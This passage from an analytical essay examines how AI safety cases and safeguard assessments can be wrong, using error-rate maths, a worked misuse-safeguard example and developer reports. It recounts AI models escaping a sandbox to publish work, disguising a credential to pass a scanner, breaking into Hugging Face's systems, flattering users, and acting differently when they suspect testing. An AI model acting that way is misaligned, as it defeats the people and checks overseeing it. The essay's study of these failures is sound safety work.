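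The grades can also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the testing report released with the models, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Under a rule with only two outcomes, the models would have been "approved" both before and after the change.

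### Choosing the argument after the results

So far the number of assessments has been fixed in advance. A developer who keeps trying until something passes is also using an any-pass rule, but with no agreed limit on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of passing an unsafe system by mistake, ten independent attempts have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the developer then writes a safety case around the attempt that passed, the error rate given in it will be 5 per cent instead of 40.

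Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and their usual remedies apply. The developer can commit to an argument and a passing score before seeing any results, or report every attempt. A reviewer can also hold each attempt to a stricter standard. If the mistaken-pass rate per attempt is 0.5 per cent, ten attempts have a 4.9 per cent chance of producing at least one mistaken pass. Agreeing on what counts as an attempt is harder, because narrowing the scope of a claim, replacing a test or moving a threshold can turn a failure into a pass as easily as a new argument can.

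A related objection is that developers test successive snapshots of a model, use the results to guide further training, and release a version that does well enough. The released version is bound to have passed, so a pass alone no longer shows that the model is safe.

How much evidence the pass still provides depends on what changes between versions. Suppose half of all versions are sound, and the tests pass a sound version 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 5 per cent of the time.

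- If each round of training produces a version that is sound or unsound regardless of the last, a version that passes has a 5.3 per cent chance of being unsound. It makes no difference how many versions failed before it.
- If a flaw in the training method affects either every version or none, ten attempts let through 40 per cent of the flawed projects and almost all of the sound ones. The chance that a released version is unsound is then about 29 per cent.
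- If the training teaches the model to pass these particular tests, the mistaken-pass rate itself goes up. At a rate of 50 per cent, even a first-time pass leaves a 36 per cent chance that the version is unsound.

So persistence is harmless when each new version is a fresh attempt at a safe model, but dangerous when the flaw survives retraining or the model learns the tests. A model might memorise the cases it is trained on and misbehave on others, or it might recognise a test and behave well only then. The second possibility has some basis in current models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remarked more often than any of their recent predecessors that they might be in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder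 to predict, and it also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the models' internal workings.

Developers can reply that their tests are not a fixed list, because red teams devise new ones as the model changes. This deals with memorised cases, but a developer who trains until its best red team finds nothing is still training until the tests pass. Developers can also keep some tests out of training and use them once, at the end. This works until the model fails one and the developer goes back to fix the problem, which makes that test part of the training process.

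Another reply is that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up earlier, when it was less skilled, so the absence of slips in earlier snapshots is separate evidence that the model isn't deceptive. This has some force if the developer examined those snapshots carefully and didn't simply train the slips away. Finally, a developer may reply that the release never depended on tests of the model's intentions, because the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever it intends. That may be true, but it replaces the original argument with an inability argument, which needs tests that can support it.

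Testing many snapshots can make a process stricter if a bad result from any of them counts against the model. Anthropic uses snapshots partly in this way when it looks for dangerous abilities. It bases its final judgement on the version it intends to release and on the trend across earlier versions, so an alarming result in an earlier snapshot still counts. The effect of testing more snapshots depends on whether a single pass or a single failure can decide the outcome.

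### Errors over a series of decisions

Even a good assessment will eventually be wrong if it is used often enough. A plan might involve twenty decisions, such as releasing a new model or giving an existing one more access, each resting on one assessment with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require each assessment to be wrong no more than about 0.26 per cent of the time.

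Tests of rare and severe harms are unlikely to reach that accuracy, and a second assessment may be easier to obtain. If each decision rested on two independent assessments, and went wrong only when both were mistaken, the chance of error would be 0.04 per cent per decision and 0.8 per cent over twenty decisions. These figures depend heavily on the assessments being independent, but the comparison shows why a plan can seem prudent at each step and still be too risky overall.

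An error of this kind leaves a decision unjustified but does not necessarily cause harm. A building with a worthless fire door may go thirty years without a fire. If one unjustified decision in ten led to harm, the chance of harm over the twenty decisions would be about 4 per cent. The plan's author could not claim credit for all of the other 96 per cent, because in some of those cases only luck would have prevented harm.

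Developers also make such decisions more often than they release new kinds of model, because safeguards change too. Help Net Security reports that the filters on Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests in early testing than those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, this is a clear improvement, since many of the blocked requests were presumably harmless. But an assessment of the old filters can't show that the new ones are as robust, and the new assessment could also be wrong.

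### From inability to safeguards

AI developers have already moved from one line of argument to another. Until May 2025 they relied on inability arguments for biological weapons, as Stein-Perlman (2025) recounts in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Within about three months, four of them said that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology and that safeguards kept the risk down:

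| Developer | Models | Month in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 | May, August |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | July, August |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August |
| xAI | Grok 4 | August (released in July) |

An inability argument can fail even if no one proves that the model has the ability. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company's tests could not rule out the level of help with weapons that its policy called ASL-3. Anthropic deployed the model with the safeguards required at that level. This is the cautious response to an inconclusive result, because the burden of proof stays with the developer.

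Developers can reasonably change their argument when the facts change, and Clymer and colleagues expected them to, but the error rate still follows the any-pass formula. Suppose a developer first tries to show inability and, if that fails, tries to show that the safeguards work. If each stage has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, the model gets through with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent.

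A developer whose inability argument has just failed also needs better evidence about its safeguards than it needed before. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each claim is 50 per cent likely beforehand and each test is right 90 per cent of the time, but that there are only two claims. After the safeguards pass their test, the chance that neither claim is true is 1 per cent if the inability test also passed, 5 per cent if nobody tested for inability, and 9 per cent if the inability test failed. To reduce that 9 per cent to 1 per cent, the safeguards test would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

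Stein-Perlman doubts that the developers had a sound safeguard argument. Such an argument must show at least two things: that the developer can stop extremists from misusing the model through its own service, and that it can stop them from stealing the model's weights, the file of numbers that would let them run it without any safeguards. He judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence on misuse through their services, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and he found xAI's claims dubious. On theft, he thought Google DeepMind's claim was credible but its level of protection was too low, and he criticised Anthropic for excluding many insiders from its security standard shortly before it took effect. He also said the developers avoided discussing the risk that a more sophisticated thief steals the weights and they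 later spread to extremists.

He was no more satisfied with the developers' earlier argument. They had claimed that the previous generation of models, which included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro, lacked dangerous abilities, and he thought their tests did not show this. If he is right, some of those approvals may have been mistaken passes that nobody noticed because stronger models soon replaced the approved ones.

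One of his doubts about the safeguards was whether they were always switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an eleven-month gap of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. In the Risk Report, the company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The claim that filters would block dangerous answers was false for those 133 million chats, whether or not any contractor asked for such an answer.

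### Two thresholds for one model

By September 2026 Anthropic was using both lines of argument for the same model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks, distinguishes two levels of ability with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit to develop new weapons.

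Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities. The argument is therefore that safeguards contain the risk from known weapons, and that the model isn't capable enough to pose the risk from new ones. Both conclusions have to be right, so the overall argument is conjunctive, and the alternatives appear within each risk.

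The judgement on CB-2 rests largely on Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model, so the evidence about Mythos 5.1 matters for both. Anthropic lists weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. It asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

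Another exercise was less reassuring. Five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a language-model expert with a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on three. The graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise, though the specialists were still modestly better at spotting technical problems. This is close to the substitution that defines CB-2, although the task was defensive and the teams only had to write a plan. Anthropic reached its "no" on the evidence as a whole and acknowledged some uncertainty, which also applies to the "no" for Opus 5.5.

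For CB-1, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having the ability and applied filters, access controls and protection against theft. The model scored above the company's threshold on two long virology tasks and more than twice the expert average on a test of virology knowledge. But on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, well short of the lower of two levels of concern. A developer looking for any pass could have used that result to argue inability.

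Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although it judged the model to be below CB-2. If that judgement is wrong, the safeguards are still in place, but whether they would be enough needs a separate argument. A well-resourced team could pass for a legitimate laboratory more easily than an amateur could, and Anthropic relaxes some biological restrictions for vetted organisations that use Mythos 5.1. The system card's summary bases the judgement about new weapons on the model's weaknesses, with the safeguards as an addition.

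Anthropic's general procedure comes closer to an any-pass rule. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that once the necessary safeguards are in place, "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential", and that the company may discuss the question in less detail. This is a reasonable way to spend limited testing time, but if the safeguards turn out to have a flaw, people will know less about what the model could do with it. In the two-claim example, this is the difference between a 5 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk.

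Anthropic has also made a series of decisions on CB-2. In July it judged Opus 5 to be below the threshold because other evidence indicated that Mythos 5, which was also below it, was still the stronger model in this field. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September and for Mythos 5.2 by 10 November. These were four decisions in less than four months, and at that pace a developer would make twenty in about two years. Anthropic judged some of these models by comparison with others, so a mistake about an early model would carry over to the later ones, and the four decisions are not independent chances of error.

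Small improvements can also add up across a series of comparisons. If each model is only modestly better than the last, no single step seems to justify a different answer, but the final model may be far more capable than the one on which Anthropic had its best evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have met that threshold. In a planning exercise with that model, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a trigger fixed in advance, Anthropic has to decide which of these results matter after seeing them.

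The definition of the threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier version of the policy described CB-2 in terms of help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The current wording, about replacing world-leading specialists, seems harder for a model to meet. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and it may be one. The company could settle whether it is by scoring the same test results against both wordings and publishing both outcomes.

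## How an assessment of a safeguard comes to be wrong

The calculations so far gave each assessment a fixed chance of a mistaken pass, such as 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure for an AI safeguard, but following an assessment from the first test to the final decision shows where errors can arise. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such an assessment in full. Three of its six authors were at AISI. The paper imagines a developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot use an inability argument and has to show that its safeguards keep the risk low.

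### From red-team results to a decision

The case concerns novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause harm. As safeguards against them, the developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters both requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans accounts, pays for reports of weaknesses and repairs the weaknesses daily.

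Experts first compile a set of harmful requests that represents the path to a particular harm. A red team then tries to get useful answers to these requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant's answer would be without safeguards). The result for each tester is a curve relating time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The method measures how long it takes people to get past the safeguards, on the assumption that they can.

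Bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. In the main test, it does not ban testers but tells them when it would have, and adds the delay a ban would have caused. A second red team estimates that delay by trying to get round the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

These results enter an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen without it. The expected damage per year is

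R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage if an attempt succeeds, p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

Safeguards reduce the risk in this model by using up time. Suppose a user of the unguarded assistant could make r requests in time s, and getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further time E(r). Then

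p_guarded(s + E(r)) = p_unguarded(s)

Some invented numbers show how Clymer and colleagues' model works. Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, each lasting 60 days, and each success causes $100 million of damage. If getting past the safeguards takes 30 of those days, a novice gets only as far as they would in 30 days without safeguards.

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected damage per year |
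|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | $100 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | $25 million |

The uplift is $20 million a year. The developer compares it with a threshold, T, which is a risk level from its safety policy expressed as a number. If T is $30 million, the developer may release the assistant, but must then keep testing it and act before the estimated risk passes T.

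The paper's numerical example concerns this last step. The authors simulated what would happen if, months after release, somebody found a method that completely defeated the safeguards. People already partway through an attempt would then make faster progress. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass T. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would have about two months to spare. The authors call the one-month period arbitrary and note that it would be too slow if the harm took only a few days.

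### What the result depends on

The overall argument is conjunctive. Among its claims are these:

- The assistant adds to the risk only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
- The requests in the test represent what those novices would ask.
- The safeguards in use are at least as strong as those in the test.
- The testers are more competent on average than the novices, have at least the same resources and have good reason to try hard.
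- The assistant behaves in the test as it would in use.
- The uplift model does not understate the risk.
- The developer responds within a month, and the safeguards stay in place.

Much of the evidence for these claims is expert judgement. The red team supplies only E, the time the safeguards take up. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time people are willing to invest, and they use tests of the model's abilities to estimate the chance of success. Since the uplift is proportional to the number of attempts, 100 attempts a year instead of 50 would raise it to $40 million. The assistant would then be over the threshold even though the test of its safeguards was perfectly accurate.

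The model also makes six simplifying assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that their number per year is fixed. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these are false, but say that a developer can make them all conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are harder to make conservative than others. For instance, the simulation assumes that a new way past the safeguards does not change how often people try, but a widely reported weakness could well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which would shorten the three months.

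### Tests that do not represent real use

A test that is accurate for the situations it covers can still mislead if those are not the situations that matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

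In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules required participants to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. Earlier models had given up when they reached the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in it and then published its work. In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. It stated this purpose in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

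OpenAI attributes the gap to how long the models worked. Its tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and many of its controls judged one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take steps that each look acceptable but together produce something nobody would have approved, so a control that judges every step correctly can still let the whole sequence through. In the example safety case, the corresponding claims are that the test requests and the model's behaviour in the test are representative.

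OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. The company checked the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following several weeks.

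The replay of old incidents is decent evidence that OpenAI repaired the faults it had found, but weaker evidence about undiscovered ones. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and it notes that the model does not necessarily misbehave in the same way twice. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

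According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. The problem is worse when a model suspects it is being tested, as Fable 5.2 sometimes does.

### Testers weaker than real adversaries

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the order covered foreign nationals, and that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new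 filter that blocks the jailbreak requests. Anthropic trained this filter within weeks, so it would presumably have done so before release if its testers had found the weakness and recognised how serious it was.

Testers can miss a weakness even if they are more skilled than the people they stand in for, because there are far fewer testers. Suppose a tester has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness and an ordinary user has a 0.1 per cent chance. Twenty testers working independently would have an 18 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.99²⁰), while ten thousand users would almost certainly find it. The example case requires the average tester to be more competent than the average novice, but testers who meet that requirement could still miss a weakness that novices find. A novice could also use a weakness that somebody else has found and published.

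To account for this, Clymer and colleagues have their red team keep working after release and watch the same public sources that novices would. They also consider motivation, since testers who own shares in the developer may prefer not to delay a release, and bored testers stop looking. Their imaginary developer therefore pays its contractors a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than the rest and offers rewards to the public.

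These measures help, but the result still depends on who did the testing. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that findings from the AI agents it uses to search for misbehaviour depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

In the worked example, suppose that the testers needed 30 days to get past the safeguards but real users need only 10. Users then get as far in 60 days as they would in 50 days without safeguards. If the chance of success at that point is 1.5 per cent, the uplift is $70 million, more than twice the threshold, but the developer's records would still show $20 million.

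### Harms that nobody listed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that no deployment test tracked it and the instructions for hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it.

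Here the tests did not cover a known risk, so the approval would have been mistaken even if every result was correct. The harm was far smaller than those that safety cases usually address, but the first claim of the example case has to rule out this kind of gap.

A list can also omit a setting in which a model is used. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests under reduced safeguards. An assessment of the public product would not have covered that use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that developers have often not applied safeguards to internal use. The example case claims that the safeguards will stay in place, partly on the grounds that no outsider is likely to be willing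 and able to remove them. But the developer can also switch them off, as Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor chats showed.

### Changes after the test

The GPT-4o update also changed a system already in use. Willison (2025) notes that the version in ChatGPT had by then received five major updates. Each one could make a sound assessment of the previous version out of date.

Safeguards also change, often for good reasons. The Decoder reports that Fable 5's new filter rejects harmless programming tasks more often, which gives Anthropic a reason to loosen it later. OpenAI made the first version of its new monitoring deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less, which the company says did not weaken it. The replay OpenAI describes took place before access was restored, so it can't show whether the later adjustments weakened the monitoring.

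In the example case, the safeguards change every 24 hours as the developer repairs them, so the results of any single test soon go out of date. The case therefore relies on continuous testing, which helps only if the developer judges the results correctly and acts on them. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

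### The chance that the argument is flawed

Some of these errors will escape any particular check, so a reader of a safety case needs some way to allow for the ones that remain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The probability of harm is therefore

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

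where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

This is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had claimed one in a billion, the answer would still be about one in ten thousand, so more precise work inside the same argument achieves nothing. The two doubts about the argument matter much more:

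| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of harm if it is flawed | Overall risk, when the report claims one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |

Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide to how often arguments are flawed. One statistical estimate for biomedical research found that this rate would be between 0.1 and 1 per cent if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted.

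They divide the possible flaws into three groups. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. In the example safety case, the theory might be wrong that lost time is what stops novices, and the model might be missing a pathway. The paper also contains an apparent misprint in a calculation, where its equation for the risk with no assistant uses the chance of success with the unguarded assistant. Anyone who copied the equation would compute the uplift in the worked example as $25 million minus $100 million, which is negative, and any safeguarded assistant would pass. A careful reader would catch the error, because the definitions above the equation make the intended meaning clear.

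Experts in a mature science can miss such flaws for years. Before a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States began work, physicists estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would have been alive to observe anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the chance of harm given a flaw is usually well below 100 per cent.

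Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report claims, but they argue that almost any alternative to an extremely low figure is higher. The effect is therefore largest for tiny claimed risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a figure that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

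Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. The reply is that nobody knows of a mechanism by which a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it. AI developers, however, name such mechanisms for AI in their own safety policies. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

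The hardest number to supply is the chance of harm if the argument is flawed. For a safeguard, there is at least a natural starting point, which is the risk without that safeguard. In the worked example, the uplift would then be $95 million instead of $20 million. If q is the chance that the assessment is flawed in this way, the expected uplift in millions of dollars is

20 × (1 − q) + 95 × q

This passes the threshold of $30 million when q is more than about 13 per cent, so the developer must be at least 87 per cent sure of its own assessment to release the assistant. Even that is a lenient standard, because an unlisted pathway could make the assistant more dangerous than the $95 million implies.

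### Do safety policies allow for what they missed?

Developers' safety policies rarely contain anything like q. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines five policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, but represents only its authors' views.

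Their central complaint is that the policies treat a developer's measurements as the truth. They show this by inserting words into quotations from the policies. Where Anthropic wrote that a safety standard "is appropriate" for its current models, they add "we believe", and where Google DeepMind wrote of models that pose severe risks, they add "we assess to". Without those words, a policy doesn't allow for a dangerous model that passes the tests. The policies let developers investigate possible false alarms but, according to the essay, don't adequately allow for dangers that raise no alarm.

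Collman and colleagues also object that the policies list foreseeable harms instead of estimating the total risk. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. They argue that this is a reason to be uncertain about the risk, not to think it small. Google DeepMind looked for the minimum abilities a model would need to do severe harm, but there may be no single minimum. Expert knowledge of biology, an exceptional ability to learn new skills, or very good long-term planning might each be enough for someone to develop an engineered pathogen. If so, a safe model would have to lack all three.

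They want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the rates of both kinds of testing error and the risk the developers are willing to accept, with reasons for each number. Even "a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated" would count. They think honest figures would show that further development is reckless, but a reader can accept the request without sharing that expectation.

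Developers have revised their policies since then, and Anthropic's graded verdicts of August 2026 do express doubt, though in words rather than numbers. Whether numbers would be better is disputed. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case declined to publish any because they found them too subjective. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues instead that decision-makers must work with the probabilities in risk management even though these are often imprecise, contested and drawn from expert opinion. This seems right for this purpose. A guess at q can't establish that a system is safe, but a developer who puts q at 20 per cent in the worked example can see that its own figures do not justify release.

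AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the example case, suggests a different answer to the charge of overconfidence. If developers set thresholds on measured safeguard effectiveness, outsiders can follow the decision, and new results can overturn it. A claim that novices need 30 days to get past the safeguards is easier to refute than a claim that the safeguards are adequate, because a tester playing a novice can disprove it by reliably getting past them in ten days. Clymer and colleagues admit that their model is a toy with very uncertain inputs, but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model partly supports this approach, since the company noticed the failures, paused access and changed its tests.

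Correction works best for quantities that somebody keeps measuring. Continued red-teaming can reveal that the safeguards take up less of an attacker's time than the developer thought. It is much less likely to reveal a pathway to harm that the test requests don't cover, and this gap worries Collman and colleagues most. Correction also takes time. OpenAI could learn from its mistakes because the model was in limited use and the damage was small, and the imaginary developer has three months before the risk passes its threshold. Clymer and colleagues offer no solution for harms that people could cause within days and leave the question to later research.

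## When several assessments are wrong for the same reason

Suppose two teams use the same list of harmful requests to test an AI model's filter. If the list leaves out a dangerous kind of request, both teams may pass a filter that lets such requests through, however carefully they work. The second pass then adds very little evidence that the filter works. Most of the error rates given so far assumed independent assessments, and they can be wrong by a factor of ten or more for a pair like this.

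### What dependence does to the error rates

Let each of two assessments pass an unsafe system by mistake with probability q. The correlation r between their errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the assessments always err together. (It is negative if one tends to be right where the other is wrong.) Then

P(both wrong) = q² + r q (1 − q)

The first term is the figure for independent errors. The second is the covariance of the errors, which is their correlation, r, multiplied by the variance of each, q(1 − q). With q = 10 per cent and r = 0.3, the result is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the errors were independent.

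A decision-maker who requires both passes will therefore approve almost four times as many unsafe systems as multiplying the error rates would suggest. Under the any-pass rule, dependence reduces the number of unsafe systems approved. The chance that at least one assessment is wrong, 2q − P(both wrong), falls from 19 to 16.3 per cent because more of the errors occur on the same systems. At r = 1 both rules approve 10 per cent of unsafe systems, so the second assessment adds nothing under either rule.

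With more than two assessments, it is easier to work with a single shared flaw, or common cause. Suppose there is a chance c that some flaw makes every assessment pass the unsafe system, and that the errors are otherwise independent. Then

P(all wrong) = c + (1 − c) qⁿ

With three assessments, q = 10 per cent and c = 2 per cent, this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent. If the assessments were independent, it would be 0.1 per cent.

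| Number of assessments | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

Adding more assessments can't bring the figure below 2 per cent, the chance of the shared flaw. A fourth assessment would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the chance of the shared flaw would lower it to 1.1 per cent.

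In a disjunctive safety case, a shared flaw makes passed assessments weaker evidence that at least one claim is true. In the earlier example with two claims, inability and working safeguards, two passes left a 1 per cent chance that neither claim was true. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that makes both tests pass whether or not the claims are true, the chance that neither is true rises to 2.8 per cent.

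The claims themselves can also be true or false together. A more capable model is more likely to have a dangerous ability, and it may also be better at getting past its monitors. Suppose each claim is still 50 per cent likely and the tests still err independently, but 80 per cent of the time the two claims are both true or both false. If a developer fails the inability test, then turns to safeguards and passes that test, the chance that neither claim is true is now 23 per cent instead of 9.

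Nuclear engineers use a simple formula for shared failures in redundant equipment, the beta-factor model. It attributes a fixed share, β, of each component's failures to causes that disable all the components at once. For two components that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two pumps fails on one demand in 1,000 and β is 10 per cent, both fail on about one demand in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million. When p is small, β is almost the same as the correlation r. Engineers can estimate β from the operating records of similar equipment. AI developers have few known cases of assessments that turned out to be wrong, so for them any value of β is largely a guess. Multiplying the two error rates also relies on a guess, because it assumes that β is zero.

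### Why working separately is not enough

Errors can coincide even if nobody shares a list of requests or talks to anyone else. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the output that most versions agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Its supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so the majority would nearly always be right.

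Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope is too optimistic. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. On that particular input, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

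P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The first term is the probability of the versions failing together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

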